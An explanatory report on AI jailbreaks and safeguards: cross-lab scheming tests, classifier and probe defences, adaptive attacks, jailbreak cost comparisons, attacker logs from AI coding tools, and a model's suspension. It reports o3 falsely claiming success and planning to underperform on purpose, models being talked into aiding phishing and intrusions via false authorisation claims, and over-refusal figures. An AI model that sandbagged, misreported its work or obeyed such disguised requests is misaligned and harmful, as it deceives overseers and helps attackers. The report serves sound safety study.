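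Giordani has a different explanation for emergent misalignment, which is that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The base model and the misaligned model gave similarly high probabilities to a reply about wanting to kill dangerous people, while the ordinary chat version gave it a much lower one. This supports the idea that alignment training suppresses harmful behaviour, though Giordani does not claim to have proved the cause. If training on insecure code does erode alignment, it must erode more than the habit of refusing, since the helpful-only GPT-4o had no refusal training and was not broadly misaligned.

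On both accounts, the harmful behaviour comes from pre-training. A model that has learned from novels should be able to write a villain's lines, so this is not alarming in itself. It matters more how easily the model behaves like a villain when nobody has asked it to. In GPT-4o, this kind of misalignment was as easy to remove as to cause. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the misaligned answers to 0.1%.

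### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

If resistance to jailbreaks were a sign of good values, the models hardest to jailbreak should also behave best when they have a chance to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic produced some evidence on this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models after relaxing some of the safeguards outside the models. They published the results in August.

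OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 questions based on StrongREJECT, with about 20 variations of each. OpenAI scored how well each model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did well, and so did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, were clearly easier to jailbreak.

The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI attributed most of this gap to its automated judge, which tended to mark tactful redirections as failures to refuse. Claude's score was also somewhat too high in one respect, because it resisted requests in certain little-used languages apparently without understanding them.

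Another part of the exercise tested whether the models would misbehave without a jailbreak. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had designed 13 tasks that gave a model working as an agent a reason to misbehave. In one task, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could get a much better result by breaking the promise. In another, it had an impossible programming job and could falsely report success. OpenAI ran each task 100 times and counted how often the model misbehaved in such ways, which the company called scheming.

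| Model | Resistance to jailbreaks | Rate of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Strong | Lowest of OpenAI's models |
| o4-mini | Strong | Highest of OpenAI's models |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Weaker | Between o3 and o4-mini |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | Strong | Lowest of Anthropic's models |
| Claude Opus 4 with reasoning | Strong | Highest of Anthropic's models |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than o4-mini but schemed less. That is hard to explain if resistance to jailbreaks measures how well a model behaves in general. The comparison covers few models, and OpenAI cautions against broad conclusions. OpenAI had also developed almost all the tasks by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved, which may have been unfair to o4-mini. Opus 4, which did not have that disadvantage, also resisted jailbreaks strongly but schemed relatively often.

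In Anthropic's tests, o4-mini did worse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on drugs and biological weapons. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail*, the requests came from simulated users, under a system prompt that encouraged the model to comply. A model that recognizes a disguised request may still comply when its system prompt tells it to help, so even resistance to misuse can vary with the method used.

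The exercise is less informative about over-refusal. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, but these were difficult questions about people and events, and the models could not look anything up. OpenAI saw the refusals as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty, though they also made the models somewhat less useful. A few were closer to over-refusal in the usual sense, as when Sonnet 4 cited privacy and would not name the building where a well-known YouTuber had married.

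### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI trains its reasoning models with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Ordinary safety training mostly leaves the model to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* says that deliberative alignment lets the model consider the company's policies when a prompt may be unsafe. If a user asks how people used to forge a certain document, for example, the model can work out that the answer would help a forger today and check the policy on forgery.

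Reasoning before replying should help with both shallow safety training and disguised requests, because the model can decode or translate a request, apply its rules to what the request means, and decide how to respond before it starts its answer.

The results from 2025 are consistent with this. The attack that most often worked on the Claude models rewords a harmful request as a question about the past, and o3 resisted it noticeably better than they did. o3 failed mostly on encoded prompts, a few little-used languages and combinations of techniques. The historical questions fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more consistently. But o3 differs from those models in more than its policy training, so the comparison can't show how much that training contributed. Reasoning also doesn't always help. In the tutor test, Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on.

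*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models. If that is right, reasoning about a policy suppresses the base model's unsafe tendencies more effectively but does not remove them.

A safety policy may also do little in situations that don't look like a request for something forbidden. OpenAI's o3 has one of the best records against jailbreaks, but in one of the company's scheming tests it noted in its reasoning that a programming requirement was unrealistic, then claimed to have met it. In another, the prompt led o3 to expect that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored high, and it planned to answer several questions wrong on purpose. OpenAI calls such cases highly atypical, since it designed the tests to provoke them.

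### From a test result to a conclusion

A successful jailbreak proves that a particular version of a model, with the safeguards running at the time, will misbehave under a particular attack. A developer can act on that without a theory of the model's values. A failed attempt supports only the claim that the attacks tried so far don't work.

Neither result shows what the model would do if nobody attacked it. Suppose two chatbots get the same score on a jailbreak test, each refusing 99 of the same 100 disguised requests. One is honest when it works alone, while the other has only become good at spotting disguised requests and lies about its work whenever lying helps it. A tester could tell them apart by giving each a task and a reason to misbehave, with no attacker involved, as OpenAI and Apollo did.

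Looking inside the model may also help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples in a model's further training were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions. It is also useful to test models with plain requests. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered a few of OpenAI's forbidden questions without any jailbreak, which suggests a gap in what their training covered rather than a weakness against attackers.

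Sometimes a model behaves well by giving way to the user. In one of OpenAI's tests, a system prompt told the models to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model gave plain medical advice, whereas a model that no user could ever talk out of its instructions would presumably have answered in verse. OpenAI scored the plain answers as failures to follow the system prompt but considered them the right thing to do.

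## How well do current safeguards hold?

No company has yet trained a model that reliably refuses every disguised harmful request. The best-defended chatbots of 2025 and 2026 therefore surround the model with other safeguards to keep harmful answers from reaching users. Under this approach, which security engineers call defence in depth, an attack that gets past one layer still has to get past the others.

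### One request, several layers

Someone might disguise a request for help with a step in making a biological weapon as a scene from a novel. Access controls are the first safeguard, since the developer may limit its most capable model to approved users or may have already banned the account. An input classifier then scans the prompt and can block it before the model starts responding. If the classifier misses the disguised request, the model may still refuse.

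If the model starts to comply, the developer has further chances to stop it. A monitor can check the model's reasoning, where the harmful purpose may be plain even if the answer will be in code. A probe, a tiny classifier attached to the model, can scan the model's internal activity for signs of harm. An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence. If all of these fail, the user gets the answer, but offline monitoring may detect a pattern in the account's requests and lead to a ban before the user has all the answers they need.

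Timm and colleagues recommend most of these layers to developers, but warn that attackers can often get around text filters by encoding text or phrasing it indirectly. Monitors that read a model's internal activity are often harder to fool because they use the model's own representation of what it is writing.

If three layers of safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers do worse, because a disguise that gets past one classifier often gets past another trained on the same examples. Combining different kinds of safeguards helps. When Anthropic compared its own safeguards, a probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did.

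In 2025, Anthropic tested different combinations of safeguards on a random tenth of the prompts that human testers had written to jailbreak Claude. A helpful-only model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it through. Safety training lowered the rate only to about 14%. An input classifier lowered it to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%.

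One layer can also hide the failure of another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the organization, which tests models for biological risks, asked early versions of OpenAI's model for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With all the safeguards on, the system refused every request. With the biological classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them all in the same test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Testing only the finished product would have produced a perfect score both before and after the repair.

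### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than most developers have about any of their safeguards. To train them, Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a written list of what they should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A helpful-only model writes requests on all the listed topics, with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic then uses other programs to translate and paraphrase the examples, wrap them in known jailbreak techniques and generate new attacks. It also adds many ordinary conversations to teach the classifiers what not to block. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

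While the chatbot is generating a reply, the output classifier estimates at each token the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply once the estimate crosses a threshold.

Anthropic first tested a prototype that favored security heavily over convenience. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 actively took part. It offered rewards of up to $15,000 and paid $95,000 in total. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of a helpful-only model's answer. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions, but none contained answers to all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as a helpful-only model would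 give, no report contained answers to more than five.

In many of the best reports, testers beat the scoring system rather than the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. One report that seemed to answer every question relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic would not have found this error by testing the classifier alone.

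To connect these results with real harm, Anthropic imagined an attacker who needs help with every step of a long process and gets a detailed answer 60% of the time. If the process has ten steps and the answers are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten about 0.6% of the time. Anthropic presents this scenario as an illustration. A real attacker could rephrase the questions that failed or take them to another chatbot, so the protection would be weaker than this calculation suggests.

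The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website. Anthropic therefore trained a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in their training, the new classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

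These results came from two different systems. Skilled people attacked the prototype, while the practical version faced only the automated test. The 2025 paper therefore did not show that one system could be both hard to jailbreak and pleasant to use.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that people could defeat the original design. In 695,000 attempts on a later version, Anthropic's bounty testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each. The input classifier checked only the prompt, and the output classifier checked only the reply. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent material for the model to reassemble, or have the model give a reply that looked harmless without the prompt. Two attacks of this type also made the answers worse, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and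 32.3% in the other.

The successor, which Anthropic published in January 2026 as Constitutional Classifiers++, reads the reply together with the prompt. Running such a classifier on all traffic would take 50% more compute than the original pair, so Anthropic put a probe in front of it. At each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and converts it into a probability of harm. The model has already produced those activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Because a flag from the probe only sends the exchange to the classifier, Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive without refusing more users.

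Bounty testers attacked the original design, two intermediate designs and the final one. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
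| Original: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final: probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. The final design clearly uses less computation than the original, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses. If the two designs were equally weak, 198,000 attempts should have exposed three or four serious weaknesses in the final one, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments during the series of tests, and the designs protected different Claude models.

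How much over-refusal fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but when it remeasured the original design for this study, the rate was 0.073%.

Bounty testers are not the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the design that uses two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts found one with automated tools and a great deal of work. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that UK AISI announced in February 2026, succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI classifier.

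### Defences tested on old attacks

In an automated test like the one with 5,681 attempts, the attacks don't change in response to the defence, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much difference this makes. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it.

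The researchers' programs repeatedly proposed prompts, observed how the defended system responded, scored the results and used the scores to write better prompts. Such attacks are called adaptive because they are adjusted to one particular defence. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

Most of the defences failed against the adaptive attacks. Two of them add markers or reminders to the prompt to keep a model on its task. Existing attacks had succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that check text for signs of an attack, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Another defence relied on attackers not knowing about a hidden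 check. It failed 76% of the time against a program that had no description of the check, and 95% once the program had one.

On the same set of scenarios, a search program succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The study is strong evidence that a defence shouldn't be trusted just because it stops a published list of jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards on leading chatbots. Ten of the 12 defences were tested against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, though the two jailbreak defences fared no better, failing at least 96% of the time. Most of the filters were small models, and the study did not test Constitutional Classifiers. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attack programs ample computing power and, for the filters, confidence scores that ordinary users never see. They wanted to learn whether a defence could be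 broken, not how much work it would take. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

There is much better evidence that a defence works when skilled people who understand it have spent many hours trying to break it and failed. Anthropic's first bounty programme came closer to that standard than its automated test, because the company told the testers how the system worked and which of their answers had passed.

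### What it costs to break a leading model

Breaking the best safeguards takes much more effort than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public jailbreak to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse. The later one took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times as much effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

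The institute had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as an unprotected model. The fortyfold difference was also measured in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Safeguards improved much less in other subjects, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems released at about the same time. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so it may be comparing two companies' safeguards rather than two generations of one company's.

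FAR.AI's tests in the summer of 2026 found similar differences between named models. Two leading models withstood everything FAR.AI tried. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to the introduction to his interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose 500 more combinations by hand. Attacks that did well on a small sample of requests were then tested on a larger one. The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

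| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit that FAR.AI calculated because it had found no working attack, and neither model is known to break at that price. By the usual rule for 95% confidence, a thousand random attacks without a success would be consistent with anywhere from zero to three working attacks per thousand.

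According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical results support a narrower claim. None of the expert's 500 attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5, whereas ten were on the earlier Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI had apparently closed that gap. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

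FAR.AI's automated judge probably made all the models look somewhat safer than they are, since it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. But the test also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Neither problem is likely to explain the difference between 385 universal jailbreaks and none.

Newer models have since replaced most of these. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to get help with a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, the estimates were 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest Gray Swan held that month, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the most resistant model,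 OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% on the least resistant.

### Why the findings differ

The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, FAR.AI found none in two systems, and Gray Swan found that the newest OpenAI models fail a few times in a hundred. These findings can all be true. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them between models.

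The tests differed most in their attackers. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and left out those that learn from a model's replies because they would have cost too much to run at scale, while the government's experts had hours to adapt their attacks. This difference can matter a lot, as with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak on it, but AISI had earlier found one in a pre-release version within six hours. A fix that OpenAI reported between the two tests may explain part of the gap.

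FAR.AI counts only jailbreaks that pass its three-quarters threshold, whereas Gray Swan's figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds. At 2.9% per attempt, 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. But that success might be a single harmful answer, with no method for getting another. A model can therefore fail regularly in Gray Swan's test and still have no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition.

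A company's safeguards may be much stronger for one subject than for another, and an average over many subjects would not show this difference. The UK AI Security Institute points out that some classifiers cover only one category of misuse, and that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to safeguard because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. The institute found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biology, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

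Results also depend on which safeguards were switched on. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 100% of requests with its biological classifiers on and 2.1% with them off. Both figures are useful, because a jailbreak may defeat the classifiers and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers, but they are not interchangeable.

Finally, safeguards change after release. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July 2026, soon after Anthropic replaced the model's cybersecurity classifier in response to a government restriction. Three weeks later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The July result may well hold for the looser version, but this is not certain.

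SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that such changes can be missing from a model's original documentation. SecureBio repeatedly gives models the same 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

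### The cost of caution

A developer could stop nearly every jailbreak by making a chatbot refuse nearly everything, but then hardly anyone would use it. Because harmful requests are very rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks will be harmful.

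The developer can make the classifier less sensitive by raising its threshold. It might then block only 100 harmless requests instead of 1,000, but catch seven of the ten harmful ones instead of nine. The value of this change depends on how much harm the two additional answers could do. Most companies would accept it if the harmful requests were for insults, but they might prefer to keep blocking the other 900 harmless requests if the harmful ones were about a biological weapon.

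An average also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly refused. If biologists send 10,000 of the million requests and receive 900 of the 1,000 mistaken refusals, the chatbot wrongly rejects 9% of their requests but only about 0.01% of everyone else's. Anthropic found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even when all of them were set to the same overall refusal rate on general conversations. A classifier with an overall rate of 0.05% could therefore still be a serious nuisance in a few laboratories.

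Scale Labs accounts for the trade-off between safety and usefulness by giving each model two scores on its FORTRESS leaderboard, one for producing potentially harmful content and another for refusing harmless requests. A model that does well only on the first may simply refuse too much. FAR.AI's comparison has no equivalent of the second score, so it can't show how often the two most secure models refused harmless requests.

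Developers can make false alarms less disruptive without weakening the classifier. Anthropic sends flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model, so a biologist with an ordinary question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Developers can also give approved researchers access with fewer restrictions, but they then have to verify who the researchers are, and a stolen account becomes more valuable.

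Monitoring a whole account also separates attackers from users flagged by mistake much better than judging a single request. With the hypothetical classifier above, an attacker who sends ten harmful requests would set off about nine alarms. A typical user who sends ten harmless requests would have about one chance in 22,000 of setting off two or more, if the classifier's mistakes were independent. The mistakes would not be independent for a virologist, whose vocabulary would trigger the classifier every time, so a developer that banned accounts automatically would lock out some of the scientists it most wants to serve.

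### Open-weight models

Almost all of these layers require the developer to run the model. When someone downloads an open-weight model, only the safety training comes with it, and users can remove that cheaply. The developer can't see what these users ask or ban them.

For example, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to produce the hundreds of detailed harmful requests they needed for their test and the reference answers for grading. They also used open-weight models to help rate the requests, because commercial models frequently refused.

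The UK AI Security Institute reports little progress in defending such models, even in experimental research. The most promising approach leaves certain dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it and users can't recover it by removing the model's refusals. Early results suggest that this can work without much damage to harmless abilities, but researchers don't yet know how precisely they can separate those abilities from dangerous knowledge.

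In 2025, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, even a perfect safeguard on a commercial chatbot would only delay unrestricted public access to a given capability. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses, and governments can prepare for open models with the same capability.

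## How much harm can a jailbreak do, and who judges it?

Tests can show how hard a chatbot's safeguards are to break, but not what people do after breaking them. The best evidence of what they do comes from cybercrime, because attackers who use AI coding tools often leave records. It suggests that many of them needed only a simple lie to get help, and that the help mattered more to some than to others.

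### What attackers left behind

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* described a large collection of such logs, along with code and configuration files, that attackers had left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the hackers mostly used closed models, whose developers had at least a chance to stop them.

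Talos, Cisco's security research group, found no ciphers or other elaborate jailbreaks in these records. Attackers usually claimed to own the system they were attacking, or described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty. Some spread a harmful job over several sessions so each piece looked innocent. Others saved a claim that they had permission in the tool's long-term memory, so it applied to every later conversation.

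These claims worked because the model couldn't check them and because security professionals make the same requests honestly. In some cases, the model agreed to a plain request at once, so the attacker didn't need a jailbreak.

The table separates what six of the attackers already had from what the AI did for them.

| Attacker | What the attacker already had | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
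| Operator of denial-of-service attacks | Apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but little knowledge of programming | Wrote the attack software, then began to object | Basic tools that worked |
| Credential thief | A publicly known exploit and some experience of running intrusions | Helped turn the exploit into an automated system | Data from 54 targets |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Access to hundreds of machines with default or weak passwords | Helped to run servers, with no record of work on the mining software | Up to 582 machines mining at once |
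| Attacker of Telegram apps | A plan to steal cryptocurrency and login details | One model refused, and an uncensored one found weaknesses | A copied database of more than 1,300 users |
| Website tester with doubtful permission | Familiarity with common testing tools | Wrote and ran a program that guessed passwords | About 1.9 million guesses and no successful login |
| Viewer of other people's cameras | Goals, login details and occasional hints | Carried out most of more than 4,200 actions on its own initiative | Recordings from live cameras, but no control of the server |

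The miner's case shows why it matters to separate the two. The conversations that Talos recovered don't connect the AI to the mining software, and the attacker got in by trying default passwords. But AI was in use throughout that person's servers and the mining made money, so a headline could easily have credited that money to the AI.

The denial-of-service operator relied much more on the AI and could not have written the software alone. This person first claimed to be testing the protection on a home network. The model objected repeatedly as the real targets became clear, but by then it had already supplied the basic tools. A safeguard that judges each request separately can easily miss this kind of misuse, because the request that reveals the purpose may come after the harmful work is finished.

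In another case, someone with tens of millions of email addresses wanted to find out which ones still worked by sending each a message about "your account". The AI correctly objected that many recipients had no such account and called the plan close to phishing. When the person claimed that the recipients were former users of his website, the AI reversed its judgement. It even made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses had come from other companies.

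That sender got a working platform that he probably could not have built himself, but it was not very good. His emails failed a standard check of their origin throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail began to limit his messages. The AI spent much of its time fixing faults that its earlier changes had caused.

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI can help them. The most capable operators it describes built a system called Hephaestus, which divided a break-in among more than a dozen specialised AI agents. No agent had the whole plan, so none received a request that looked like a complete attack. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused requests.

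Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared a year of attacks that used Anthropic's models with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They question the old assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. If an AI tool can supply techniques that its user doesn't understand, a long list of techniques is weaker evidence about the user than it once was. This is compatible with the finding that skilled users still get better results.

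### How far the evidence goes

The Talos records are strong evidence that simple lies can work on widely used AI tools, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that safeguards "did not provide much protection". Talos doesn't report how often the models refused, and people who gave up after a refusal had less reason to build up the servers and files that Talos later found.

Some refusals held, at least for a time. Models asked several users for proof of authorisation, and one declined to run an exploit against a working website. The same tool then helped that user attack other systems after the user briefly claimed ownership. The person who attacked Telegram apps spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one, so the refusals delayed the theft but did not prevent it.

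Stricter refusals would also have affected people like one apparently legitimate researcher in the records, who used AI to produce more than 40 reports for a company that had invited such testing. The researcher told the model which systems were in and out of bounds, but a dishonest user could write similar instructions.

The records also can't establish uplift, because they don't show what the same people would have done without AI. Readers can infer that the denial-of-service operator needed help and that the miner mostly didn't, but not how many hours AI saved the credential thief, who started from a public exploit.

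The same problem affects a more ambitious case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions.

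That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much the group gained by using it. The attackers chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Claude probably contributed mainly speed and labour, which still matters if it lets a small team attack 30 organisations at once.

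There are early signs that AI is also adding expertise. Larsen, in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, reports that Google's threat analysts have for the first time found a criminal using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that they believe AI helped develop. The finding doesn't establish that anyone had to jailbreak a model to get that help.

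### Fable 5 from release to suspension

In June 2026, all users of a leading model lost access to it for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over one jailbreak. The dispute was about what an attacker might do with the jailbreak, and nobody had shown that an attacker had used it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, so its safeguards had to prevent users from accessing that ability.

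Anthropic had doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before the launch. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of the testers found a universal jailbreak, though the company expected somebody eventually would.

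Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have broken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that this fell short of a true jailbreak. Both could be right if Pliny got the model to break its rules without getting serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack. In its 12 June statement, which does not mention Pliny, Anthropic said every potential jailbreak disclosed to it so far had produced either harmless answers or minor findings.

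Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by rewording a request as routine code work. Their report reached the US government.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

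The government cited its national security powers. Anthropic, which opposed the order and was losing business because of it, said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Officials may have had a reason for caution that Anthropic didn't discuss in its statement. If rewording a request could unlock even a small part of Mythos 5's capabilities, nobody could be sure on the first day how much more it might unlock.

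Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object in principle to the government having such a power, but it wanted a law that set out a transparent process with decisions based on technical facts.

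### The return of Fable 5

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. It gave the same task to other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

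The company also trained the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique almost every time but raised more false alarms. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but it is less conclusive about the technique that produced them. Although weaker models also found the easy flaws in the report, the technique might find harder ones in another program. To rule that out, someone would have to try it on flaws that only Fable's underlying model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

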